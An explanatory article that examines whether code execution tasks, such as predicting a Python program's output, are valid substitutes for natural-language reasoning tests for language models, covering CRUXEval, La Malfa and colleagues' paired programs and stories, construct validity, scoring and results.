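# Code execution tasks as synthetic benchmarks for reasoning in language models, and whether they are valid

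## What is a code execution task, and why use one to test reasoning?

A code execution task gives a computer program and an input and asks what the program will output, or what value one of its variables will hold partway through. The test-taker must work out the answer without running the program. Researchers give these tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a computer can generate thousands of them with answers that are certain to be correct. Some researchers also propose using the scores as an easier substitute for reasoning tests written in ordinary language, but this needs much more evidence to justify than testing models on code execution itself.

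The most direct statement of the proposal comes from La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*. One of their examples is this program in Python, a widely used programming language (the notes after each `#` are only for the reader, and Python ignores them):

```
a0=-1; a1=0; a2=-6   # starting values
a1 += a2             # first update
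a0 = a2              # second update
a0 -= a0             # third update
a1 = a0              # fourth update
a0 -= a2             # fifth update
```

Each name holds a number. A plain equals sign copies the value on the right into the name on the left, `+=` adds the right-hand value to the left-hand variable, and `-=` subtracts it. The model sees the program and a request for the final value of one variable, say `a0`. Going through it line by line gives this:

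| After the line | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a0=-1; a1=0; a2=-6` | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| `a1 += a2` | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| `a0 = a2` | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| `a0 -= a0` | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| `a1 = a0` | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| `a0 -= a2` | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Each row is a state, which is the values of all the variables at one point. The sequence of lines and states is the program's trace. The last line subtracts -6 from 0, so the answer is 6.

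A model can find the final value of `a0` without tracing every update. The line `a0 -= a0` sets `a0` to zero, whatever happened earlier. Only one later line changes `a0`, and it subtracts `a2`, which has been −6 since the start, so `a0` ends at 6. Only these two of the five updates affect the answer, so a model could skip the other three, or get them wrong, and still answer correctly.

La Malfa and colleagues call the part of a program that suffices for the answer its critical path. They build a class of items in which that path is shorter than the program, to test whether models can ignore irrelevant code. Finding the lines that matter is arguably better reasoning than working through every line. Still, a correct output does not prove that the model carried out every step. The model may also have used a less respectable shortcut, such as recognising a famous algorithm and reciting its usual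 result.

### Marking, and what the model may use

Running each program in an interpreter, the software that executes Python code, produces the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key or judge free-form replies. La Malfa and colleagues compare the program's result with the model's answer and report the share of answers that match. For numerical answers, they also report how far off the model was on average.

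*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) marks more strictly, giving a model the same program with several different inputs and awarding credit only if the model gets every output right. On the easier set of programs, a model must predict about seven outputs correctly to earn one point, so the study's percentages are not comparable with those from studies that mark each input separately.

The model must not have access to an interpreter. In 2024 this hardly needed stating, but models now routinely work as agents that can run code, and an agent that can run a program doesn't need to reason about it. According to *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2, working inside a coding tool, solved all 1,600 tasks in CRUXEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in under five minutes each. That score is not evidence of what the model can work out unaided. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real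 Programs* (2026) calls the proper condition "model-only", meaning that the model gets the source code and the input, with tools, retrieval and code execution switched off.

A model can answer in different ways, which measure slightly different things. It may answer directly, writing the program's output before anything else. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, so a direct answer gets no more working time for a long program than for a short one.

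Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, removed that limit by having a model write the trace into a "scratchpad", listing each executed line and the state after it. On 200 small synthetic programs, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a model with about 137 billion parameters from 20% to 41.5% when the model was trained on examples. With only three worked examples in the prompt and no training, accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, but the researchers had to relax the marking for the 26.5% figure because the model kept giving the final value under the wrong variable name.

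Writing out the steps did not always help. When trained on only a few hundred human-written programs, the scratchpad model got every test case right for 5% of programs, compared with 10% for the direct model. After Nye and colleagues added many more traces to the training data, the scratchpad model outperformed the direct model, reaching 26.6% at best.

Later models write out their steps if a prompt asks them to, a practice known as chain of thought. When Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CRUXEval*, GPT-4 improved from 63% to 81.9% at predicting outputs, while the much weaker Code Llama 13B did not improve. La Malfa and colleagues found that, on straight-line programs like the one above, most errors came when the model gave a final result without writing out its steps.

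A reasoning mode goes further: developers train the model to write out long working before it answers. Gao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, the same request to think step by step. Averaged over short programs written by five different models, V3 scored 59.2% and R1 scored 84.2%. A score of 60% on code execution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much working the model wrote. A low score when the model answers directly may mean only that it had no room to work, whereas a low score after pages of working suggests that it has trouble following the procedure itself.

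### The case for using code

Gu and colleagues address why it matters whether a language model can work out a program's output when an interpreter can do it perfectly. They argue that a good code model should understand code as a strong programmer does. This is a fair answer if the subject is programming. Proponents of code execution as a test of reasoning need a different answer, because they are interested in the output only as evidence of reasoning ability.

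La Malfa and colleagues observe that many reasoning problems have an underlying procedure. For example, working out how many goods two people each hold after several rounds of exchange requires adding, subtracting and keeping track of the totals, as does simulating the program above. They pair five such problems with programs and point out that carrying out each step correctly is "a sufficient condition" for solving problems of this sort. So a model that can reliably simulate procedures can solve such a problem, at least once it has the procedure for it.

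Code also specifies steps without the ambiguity of ordinary language. When a model gets a story problem wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it misread a sentence or lost count. A program leaves much less room for misreading. Code tasks are also easier to produce in large numbers. Good story problems often have to be carefully written by hand, whereas code simulation scales better because it needs no manual labelling, according to La Malfa and colleagues on the project page for their paper. A generator (the program that produces the items) can also make them harder by adding instructions or nesting loops more deeply.

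They conclude that if scores on the story and code versions of a problem correlate strongly, researchers can test on code alone.

The point about cost is the hardest to dispute. The claim about sufficiency is true almost by definition, since simulating every step is enough to solve the problem. But simulation is not necessary, as the short route to `a0` shows, so a model could be poor at it and still solve the story another way. The claim also assumes that the model already has a procedure to follow. La Malfa and colleagues themselves describe reasoning benchmarks as requiring a model to turn a natural-language prompt into a procedure and then carry it out faultlessly, whereas a program supplies the procedure. Removing ambiguity makes errors easier to diagnose, but it may also remove part of what the original problem tested.

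"High-order" is the proponents' own label, and they explain it mostly by example. Their examples are theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), planning, and a further category that they call high-order reasoning, for which they cite research on analogies. In their account, all three require turning a description into a procedure and carrying it out without error. They do not claim that all reasoning works this way, and they say explicitly that some reasoning tasks have no equivalent in code.

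### From learning to execute to a proxy for reasoning

The task predates the claim that it tests reasoning. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that predates today's language models, to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict the integer they would print. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times in a loop, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. They controlled difficulty through the number of digits in the integers and how deeply operations could nest. The network saw the correct earlier digits while predicting each new one, so the scoring was lenient. Zaremba and Sutskever wanted to know what such networks could learn, and made no claim about reasoning in general.

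Seven years later, Nye and colleagues were interested in something closer to understanding. Language models had begun to write working programs but could not predict what those programs would do when run, which suggested that the models did not accurately represent what the code meant.

CRUXEval turned the task into a standard benchmark. Gu and colleagues gave Code Llama 34B, a model for writing code, the names of 69 functions from Python's standard library, most of them for handling text. They had it write short functions that used them, along with test inputs, which produced about 102,000 functions. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without notes, so they automatically filtered out functions that were too long, too slow or unpredictable, or that needed serious arithmetic. They then picked 800 of the remaining functions at random, each 3 to 13 lines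 long.

Each function yields two tasks. In output prediction, the model gets an input and must give the function's output. In input prediction, it gets an output and must find any input that would produce it. Software grades both by running the function on the input and checking that it returns the output. For example, one function removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing because the string ends in "e". The second step leaves "xxxxaa", but GPT-4, answering directly, gave "xxxx".

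Scores have since risen gradually. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% on output prediction for Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on execution traces.

CRUXEval's stated subject was still code understanding. In the same month, January 2024, *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) presented six sets of code tasks, from straight-line programs to nested loops and sorting, as a way to learn about algorithmic reasoning more generally. The 2025 paper extends that work by systematically pairing programs with natural-language counterparts, and it makes the proxy claim explicit. By then, researchers hoped to draw much broader conclusions from a task that had hardly changed in a decade.

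### What it would take for the score to count

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they too test for things that nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, a concept that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept to language models and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the score. A high score on programs like the worked example is good evidence that a model can follow a list of additions and subtractions, but so far rather poor evidence that it can plan a journey. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence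 of construct validity.

That evidence comes in several kinds. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover all the important parts of an ability. A benchmark made only of additions and assignments has little content validity as a test of executing programs, since it leaves out loops and conditions. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts later performance. An execution score would have predictive validity if it predicted how well a model later kept a warehouse's stock records.

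Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that work differently. The models that do best at a program about exchanging goods should also do best when the same exchanges are described in a story. Discriminant validity means that a test correlates less with tests of other abilities. If execution scores tracked scores on plain arithmetic drills as closely as they tracked scores on planning problems, the benchmark might really be testing arithmetic. CRUXEval may have a similar problem. *Debugging code world models* reports that text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions, which suggests that part of the score reflects how well a model handles individual characters.

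Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it, so two tests that share a method will tend to correlate even if they measure different traits. Gu and colleagues found that models' scores on input prediction and output prediction correlate strongly, and took this as a hint that code reasoning generalises across tasks. They may be right, but the two tasks use the same 800 functions in nearly the same format, so some of the correlation was to be expected anyway.

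The proxy proposal is closest to what Cronbach and Meehl call concurrent validity, which an investigator studies when "one test is proposed as a substitute for another". Their example is a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. To justify the substitution, they require the two tests to correlate so closely that each captures almost everything the other reliably measures. If the correlation is weaker, they wrote, the investigator must either keep both tests or do the longer work of construct validation.

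## How is a reasoning problem turned into a program that can be generated at scale?

Comparing scores on stories with scores on programs requires writing the same problem in both forms. La Malfa and colleagues start with a procedure and present it in the prompt either as Python or as a story in ordinary language. They run the Python to get the correct answer for both versions. They built five pairs of tasks this way.

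### The five pairs

The first pair matches straight-line code, which has no loops or conditions, with a story about people exchanging goods. In a made-up example, Ann has 5 apples and Bob has 2. Ann gives Bob 3 apples, and Bob then gives 1 back. How many apples does Ann have?

```
ann=5; bob=2
ann -= 3; bob += 3   # Ann gives Bob 3
bob -= 1; ann += 1   # Bob gives 1 back
```

To get the answer, 3, a model has to carry out simple steps in order and keep the totals up to date. La Malfa and colleagues make the items harder by increasing the number of operations from 10 to 50. They see the task as a model of any situation in which things keep changing, and they connect it with planning and theory of mind. The connection with theory of mind is weak, since the number of apples Ann has doesn't depend on what Bob believes.

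The second pair adds trades that have nothing to do with the question. Suppose Cara and Dan are trading apples as well, and the question is how many Bob has:

```
ann=5; bob=2; cara=9; dan=4
cara -= 3; dan += 3
ann -= 1; bob += 1
dan -= 2; cara += 2
```

Bob ends with 3, and only `bob += 1` affects the answer. In the experiments, the critical path (the instructions that affect the answer) stayed at 5 instructions while the whole problem grew from 10 to 50, so the number of irrelevant instructions rose from 5 to 45. This is a neat design because it adds distraction without adding relevant work.

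La Malfa and colleagues call these distractions "extraneous load", a term from cognitive load theory, citing the psychologists Sweller and Chandler. The theory is about how much people can hold in mind while they learn. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help with the task, such as finding one's way around a badly drawn diagram. The term applies only loosely to language models, because a person hearing about Cara and Dan has to remember Bob's total, whereas a model can refer back to any earlier line of the prompt.

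The third pair is about "intrinsic load", the complexity of the material itself. A model now has to report several values at once. For example, Ann has 5 apples, Bob has 2 and Cara has 4. Ann gives Bob 2, Bob gives Cara 1, and Cara gives Ann 3. How many does each have?

```
ann=5; bob=2; cara=4
ann -= 2; bob += 2
bob -= 1; cara += 1
cara -= 3; ann += 3
```

The answer is 6, 3 and 2. La Malfa and colleagues call the code version "parallel paths" and the story version a "clique" exchange, after the mathematical term for a group whose members are all connected to each other.

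The fourth pair tests repeated calculation. A bakery bakes 4 loaves a day, 5 days a week. How many does it bake in 3 weeks? The program puts one loop inside another:

```
loaves=0
for week in range(3):
    for day in range(5):
        loaves += 4
```

The last line runs 15 times, which gives 60 loaves. Each additional nested loop adds only a line or two but multiplies the work. In their code-only tests, La Malfa and colleagues nested loops up to nine deep. With ten passes per loop, the innermost line would run a billion times, so a model can only succeed at that depth by finding a formula. They kept the answers between −1,024 and 1,024 so that large numbers would not add to the difficulty.

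The last pair is about putting things in order. Four parcels weigh 12, 7, 31 and 20 kilograms, and the question is which is the second heaviest. The program sorts the same numbers, here with bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order:

```
kg=[12, 7, 31, 20]
for sweep in range(3):
    for i in range(3):
        left, right = kg[i], kg[i+1]
        if left > right:
            kg[i], kg[i+1] = right, left   # swap
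```

The list ends as 7, 12, 20, 31, so the answer is the 20-kilogram parcel. More objects make the item harder.

### Do the two versions match?

Each of Ann and Bob's trades needs two instructions, because a trade changes what two people have and a line of code changes one variable. La Malfa and colleagues write that they model each exchange as an addition, subtraction or assignment, but they use the same scale of 10 to 50 for exchanges and for lines of code, so it is unclear whether a trade counts as one instruction or two. The trades in their stories do affect both people, since one of the common errors they found in GPT-4o's answers was to subtract goods from one person without adding them to the other.

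This difference could make a model look worse at reading stories than programs, even if it is equally good at both. Suppose one line of code stands for one trade, so a story with 50 trades has 100 changes to track and its program has 50. If a model gets each change right 99% of the time, and every change matters, it will solve about 61% of the programs (0.99^50) and 37% of the stories (0.99^100). Both scores would also fall as the items got longer, so they could correlate strongly despite the mismatch.

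Trades also follow rules that random code can break. The total number of apples stays the same, and nobody can have −6 of them. An instruction like `a0 = a2` copies a number, but Ann can't copy Bob's apples. Many random programs therefore can't be turned into a sensible story about trading. It would be safer to generate the trades first and translate each one into two instructions.

The other pairs have mismatches too. In the code-only version of parallel paths, each loop changes its own variable, so a mistake in one loop doesn't affect the other answers, but in a clique of traders, one misread trade makes two people's totals wrong. The ranking question doesn't require sorting, since a model can find the second heaviest parcel by going through the list once and remembering the top two. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that sorting is not the most efficient method and say they chose it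 because it is more intuitive.

Describing a repeated calculation as a story brings back the ambiguity that code was supposed to remove. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of someone who buys an apple every day of the week, mention that a week has five working days, and ask how many apples that makes in two months. They intend the working days as a distraction. But two consecutive months can last from 59 to 62 days, and a reader who thinks only working days count will answer a little over 40. The program gives only one number, which is used as the correct answer to the story, so a model could interpret the story sensibly and still be marked wrong.

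### The generator

Straight-line programs need only a simple generator. One with five variables could work like this:

1. Name the variables `a0` to `a4` and draw a random starting number for each.
2. Draw *n* instructions. For each one, pick a variable to change, an operation (`=`, `+=` or `-=`) and a variable to read from.
3. Pick the variable to ask about.
4. Run the program and store that variable's final value as the answer.
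5. Throw the item away if it is trivial.

The number *n* sets the difficulty. There are 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 possible instructions and more than five quintillion possible sequences of ten, so a tester can use new items every time. Published tests lack this advantage. When La Malfa and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the beginnings of items from a well-known object-tracking test, it continued them almost word for word, including the answers.

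The fifth step is easy to neglect. One sample item from La Malfa and colleagues (2024) is about a variable `a9`, which starts at 10, changes several times and ends at 10. A model could get it right by repeating the starting value and ignoring the rest of the program. The code comments mark four lines as the critical path, but the last of the four overwrites the results of two others, so only two lines affect the answer.

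Another printed program has 20 instructions. Three of them, such as `a3 = a3`, do nothing. How many of the rest matter depends entirely on the question:

| Variable in the question | Instructions that affect the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| `a4` | 2 | 20 |
| `a3` | 6 | −19 |
| `a0` | 14 | −21 |

The results would list all three questions as length 20, although one needs seven times as many steps as another. Program length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the generator also controls how much of the program affects the answer.

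A generator can count the relevant instructions by working backwards from the end of the program. It keeps a list of needed variables, starting with the one in the question, and skips any line that changes a variable not on the list. Lines that change a listed variable count as relevant. If `a3` is on the list, the line `a3 += a1` adds `a1` to the list. If `a4` is on the list, the line `a4 = a3` replaces `a4` with `a3`, because the old value of `a4` no longer matters. The generator needs special rules for lines like `a3 = a3`, which it can ignore, and `a0 -= a0`, where it can take `a0` off the list. It can then discard items with too few relevant steps, or use the count as the difficulty setting.

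### Scoring

La Malfa and colleagues use three measures. Write *y* for the correct answer to an item, *ŷ* for the model's answer and *N* for the number of items. The first two are:

```
accuracy            = (number of items where ŷ = y) / N
mean absolute error = (sum of |ŷ − y| over all items) / N
```

Mean absolute error distinguishes small errors from large ones, but a single large error can dominate it. Suppose one model gets 29 of 30 items right and is off by 2,048 on the last, while another is off by 1 on every item. Their mean absolute errors are about 68 and 1, so the model that got every item wrong appears far better. La Malfa and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes stopped partway and gave no answer. Accuracy can count that as wrong, but absolute error can't be calculated without a number.

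Items with several outputs need partial credit. A model that gets each of nine independent values right 95% of the time will get all nine right only 63% of the time, so marking the whole list as right or wrong lowers its score as lists get longer, even if its accuracy on each value stays the same. La Malfa and colleagues therefore use the Levenshtein (edit) distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. They divide it by the length of the longer list and subtract that from 1 to get a similarity between 0 and 1.

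One item that La Malfa and colleagues printed in 2024 has the correct answer −1024, 1024, 1, 21, −20. The model gave −1 for the third value and got the other four right. This answer scores zero for accuracy, but its edit distance is 1 and its similarity is 0.8. However, their printed formula doesn't match their description, because it has the symbol for the overlap between two sets where the distance should be. Unlike the distance, the overlap increases as answers improve, and it ignores the order of the values. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the description.

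### What cheap items buy

The main benefit of cheap items is precision. A model's score on a sample of items differs by chance from the score it would get on all the items the generator could produce. For a model that gets a share *p* of *N* independent items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At a score of 50%, where the margin is widest, this gives:

| Items | Margin of error |
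|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 90 | ±10 points |
| 1,070 | ±3 points |
| 9,600 | ±1 point |

La Malfa and colleagues ran 90 items at each difficulty setting, in three batches of 30. A score of 50% at one setting could therefore reflect a true score anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing the margin of error from about 10 points to 3 takes about twelve times as many items. A generator can produce these in seconds, while writing the stories by hand would be a lot of work. The tester still has to pay for the model's answers, which can be long. Extra items also make the score more precise without correcting any mismatch between story and program.

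It is unclear how much work code saves compared with hand-written stories. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how much work a story takes to write or how often hand-written ones contain errors. They probably didn't write their trading stories one by one, since some have 50 exchanges and the answers come from running code. A template such as "[name] gives [name] [number] apples" could produce these stories as easily as a template produces code. If so, code saves very little work on these tasks. It would save work on richer stories that no template can write, but a generator can't automatically produce matching programs for those either, so someone would have to work out the procedure in each story by hand.

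### When the items are wrong

Running a program guarantees that the stored answer is its output, but the program may still differ from what its designer intended.

Some of the sorting programs in the appendix by La Malfa and colleagues are labelled with the wrong algorithm. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and moves it to the front, while insertion sort takes the next item and slides it into place among those already sorted. In the appendix, the recursive versions of the two (those in which the function calls itself) are the same code, which implements selection sort. The non-recursive listings for bubble sort and selection sort are also identical, and both implement bubble sort. All four listings sort correctly, so the answers are right. But if the experiments used the code as printed, any difference between a model's scores on recursive "insertion sort" and recursive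 "selection sort" is due to chance.

Another mistake affects what a result means. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues tested a bubble sort that was meant to put numbers in descending order, with a more convoluted way of swapping neighbours. With the variable name shortened, the two lines that do the swapping are:

```
v[j]   = max(v[j], v[j+1])
v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

The first line overwrites `v[j]` before the second line uses its old value, so the smaller number is lost whenever it comes first. Given 1, 3, 2, the program returns 3, 3, 2 instead of 3, 2, 1. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both scored zero on this program, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to the convoluted swap. If they ran it as printed, a model that took it for a working sort would have failed nearly every time. That is a fair failure on a code execution task, which tests whether the model can tell what the program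 does, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can sort. Comparing the program's output with that of Python's own sorting function would have exposed the bug.

The bug went unnoticed because the program runs without errors. Programs that crash are easier to catch, but only if someone runs them. La Malfa and colleagues also tried putting a worked example in the prompt. Its program assigns values to `a0`, `a1` and `a2` and then adds to `a4`, which doesn't exist yet, so Python would stop with an error. The explanation below it assumes `a4` started at 4. They found that worked examples didn't help, and suggest that models already know the format and that the examples use up space. The faulty example may also have contributed to this result.

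People can also introduce errors when they select and label answers by hand. La Malfa and colleagues label as correct a simulation in which the model starts with 1, multiplies by −2 ten times and gets −1024. The result should be 1024, because an even number of minus signs cancels out.

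## Do models do equally well on a program and on the same problem in words?

Models sometimes do equally well on both, at least on average. When La Malfa and colleagues gave three language models matching programs and stories, the two sets of scores often moved together as the problems got harder. In some cases, though, one version was much harder, and which one depended on the model. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical average scores for reasoning in words and simulating code, but the models failed most of the problems either way. Neither group reports how often a model solves the same individual problem in both forms, which a tester most needs to know before replacing one form with the other.

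### Six pairs and three models

La Malfa and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, prompting them to reason step by step. Besides the five pairs described earlier, they used a sixth, based on an existing test of tracking objects as they move, with each move rewritten as a variable assignment.

The results appear as graphs with comments, without a table of scores. The comments come to this:

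| Program and story | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line code and trades | Better on stories | Better on programs | Similar on both |
| The same with irrelevant steps | Strongly correlated | Program score falls to zero | Better on programs |
| Several answers at once | Correlated | Correlated, with a gap | Correlated |
| Nested loops and repeated calculations | Correlated, lower in words | Correlated, lower in words | Correlated, lower in words |
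| Sorting and ranking | Harder programs become easier | Harder programs become easier | Correlated |
| Object tracking | Very good on both | Very good on both | Much better on programs |

For straight-line code, La Malfa and colleagues conclude that a program is "a faithful proxy" for the same problem told as a story. But on the longer problems, GPT-4 did better on the stories and GPT-4o did better on the programs. Some of this may be chance, since with 90 items at each setting the margin of error is about 10 points. If the differences are real, testing only on programs makes GPT-4o look better relative to GPT-4 than testing on stories does, which is a serious fault if the test is meant to compare models.

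The clearest mismatch came from programs with irrelevant lines. GPT-4o did well on the short ones, but its score dropped to zero as they got longer. Only five instructions mattered at any length, so it could in principle have ignored the rest. Instead it often stopped partway through its working, skipped updates, or kept using a variable's old value after the program had set it to zero. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that limits on reply length were partly to blame. GPT-4o also made mistakes with minus signs and with numbers that doubled several times. Neither difficulty comes up in a story about trading apples, so these mistakes lowered only the program score.

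All three models scored lower on repeated calculations described in words than on nested loops. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to the noise of natural language and say that an error analysis in their appendix confirms it. However, that analysis covers only the trading and object-tracking tasks. Ambiguous stories, like the one about buying apples on working days, may explain some of the difference.

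The strangest result was in sorting, where the programs became easier for GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the number of objects grew. A model that carried out every comparison and swap should find a longer list harder. The paper's explanation is that models recognise familiar sorting routines and skip the execution. If so, the program and the word problem tested different abilities, and a match between their scores would have been a coincidence.

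GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well on both versions of the object-tracking task, but their scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly differ between code and words. If the two models had memorised the published test, as a version of GPT-3.5 apparently had, their scores in words may also owe more to memory than to tracking. Llama, the only model with room to show a difference, did much better in code than in words.

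### Why matching curves are weak evidence

La Malfa and colleagues make a strong correlation their condition for testing on code alone. They describe several of their correlations as strong but don't give a correlation coefficient for any pair. The coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, runs from −1 to 1. For the trading pairs, each model has only five difficulty settings, from 10 to 50 operations, so a coefficient would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

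Even a coefficient close to 1 would prove little, because almost any two tasks correlate if both get harder with length. Suppose a model gets each step of a program right 99% of the time. Suppose it can also write words backwards, and gets each word right 97% of the time. One slip spoils the whole answer in either task. The expected scores are then 0.99^*n* and 0.97^*n*, where *n* is the number of lines or words:

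| Lines or words | Program | Words backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% |
| 40 | 67% | 30% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99 because longer items give the model more chances to make a mistake on both tasks. This does not show that writing words backwards is a good substitute for executing programs. The correlation also does not measure the gap between the scores, which is 39 points at the longest setting.

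The programs and stories in these experiments plainly both require a model to keep totals. But the curves would fall in much the same way whether or not the model used one ability for both, so they can't show whether it does.

A better test would keep the difficulty fixed and compare many models. If the models that do best on 30-line programs also do best on stories with 30 changes, length can't explain the agreement. Three models are far too few for this, because they can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would give the same ranking one time in six.

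Another good test would look at individual items. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 programs right and 50 of the 100 matching stories. Those equal scores are compatible with very different results:

| | Same items solved | No relation between items |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 50 | 25 |
| Only the program right | 0 | 25 |
| Only the story right | 0 | 25 |
| Both versions wrong | 50 | 25 |

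In the first case, whatever makes a program hard for the model also makes its story hard. In the second, the model's result on a program doesn't help predict its result on the story. Real results will fall somewhere between the two, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. Testers should therefore give the model each version at least twice. If its answers to the program and the story differ no more often than its answers to the same program on two attempts, the two versions are about as interchangeable as they can be.

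All the items would also have to require the same number of relevant steps. Otherwise, the differences in length alone would tend to make a model get both the program and the word version of a problem right, or both wrong.

### What changes when only the form changes

A model can answer nearly all questions in a test correctly and still be inconsistent when they are reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this with logic questions written in words, not code. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across all the rewordings of a question only 60.3% of the time. It had most trouble with contrapositives, such as changing "if it rains, the street gets wet" to "if the street isn't wet, it isn't raining". With high reasoning effort, its consistency rose to 85.4%. The best model tested,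 o4-mini, reached 96.9%.

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that between 21.1% and 37.5% of models' answers changed when a problem was rewritten in a logically equivalent form. Explaining the replacement rules in the prompt did not fix this inconsistency.

Even changing how a number is written can affect whether a model gets a problem right. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five models the same problems with the quantities written as decimals, fractions, percentages and other forms. The models got 96.9% to 99.6% of the standard versions right, but they got every version right for only 84.8% to 98.1% of problems. Some apparent failures were correct answers that the marking software rejected because it couldn't read one common form of scientific notation. Correct answers could easily be rejected in the same way when programs are compared with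 word problems, since a model may answer a program with a bare number and a story with a sentence.

If rewording a problem can change a model's answer, switching from English to Python probably can too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to repeating the paired experiments on newer models. Its benchmark, StateBench, generates a sequence of changes to a set of variables and writes the same sequence in six formats, including code with integers, filling in spreadsheet cells and painting cubes.

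The format made a large difference to the open models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. On the easiest items, small models scored almost perfectly when the sequence was in the format of RULER, an existing test of how models handle long texts, but did little better than guessing when the same sequence was presented as spreadsheet cells. The larger models also handled longer sequences in the RULER format. A low score in one format could therefore mean that a model can't track the changes, or only that it can't track them in that format.

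StateBench also includes four much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well when each change gave a variable a new value. When variables increased by some amount or swapped values, accuracy collapsed on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* doesn't compare the formats for these four models, so it doesn't show whether the best current models still do better in one format than another.

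Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for differences inside five small models. They wrote 54 pieces of reasoning in several forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. While a model was processing one form, they replaced part of its internal state with the state produced by another form, then checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they put the English state into the mathematical version, 65% to 73% of these tokens stayed the same, compared with only 16% to 22% for the Python version.

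Yuan and Su argue that models represent descriptions differently from procedures, which would be a problem for a test that replaces stories with programs. But putting the English state into the Chinese version preserved only 27% to 50%, even though both are prose descriptions of the same reasoning. The measure may therefore depend heavily on what sort of text normally comes next, so it is weak evidence of a difference in the reasoning itself.

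### What if the model writes the program?

Tong and colleagues started from a different question. Language models do much better on many problems if they can write a program and run it, but this changes two things at once: the model expresses its solution in code, and a computer carries it out. To separate the two, they compared three conditions:

- **Words:** The model reasons in ordinary language, and the prompt forbids code.
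- **Simulated code:** The model writes a Python program, works through it in words and gives an answer, all in one reply.
- **Run code:** A Python interpreter runs the program from the simulated-code condition.

Comparing words with simulated code shows what code contributes when no computer runs it. The program is the same whether the model simulates it or a computer runs it, so any difference between those two results comes from the computer.

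They used 40 tasks with answers that software could check, including arithmetic, sorting, finding the shortest path through a network and planning a salesman's route. There were 1,113 problems, and six models attempted each problem in three separate runs, which gives 20,034 attempts per condition. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Words | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|
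| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Before rounding, the average score was 0.15 points higher with simulated code than with words (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). The interval rules out an average difference of even one point, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. Running the code added another 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71).

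The models struggled mostly with execution. When running a program gave the correct answer, the models got the same answer by simulating it only about a third of the time. In 1.61% of attempts, the simulation gave the right answer even though the program failed or returned a wrong one.

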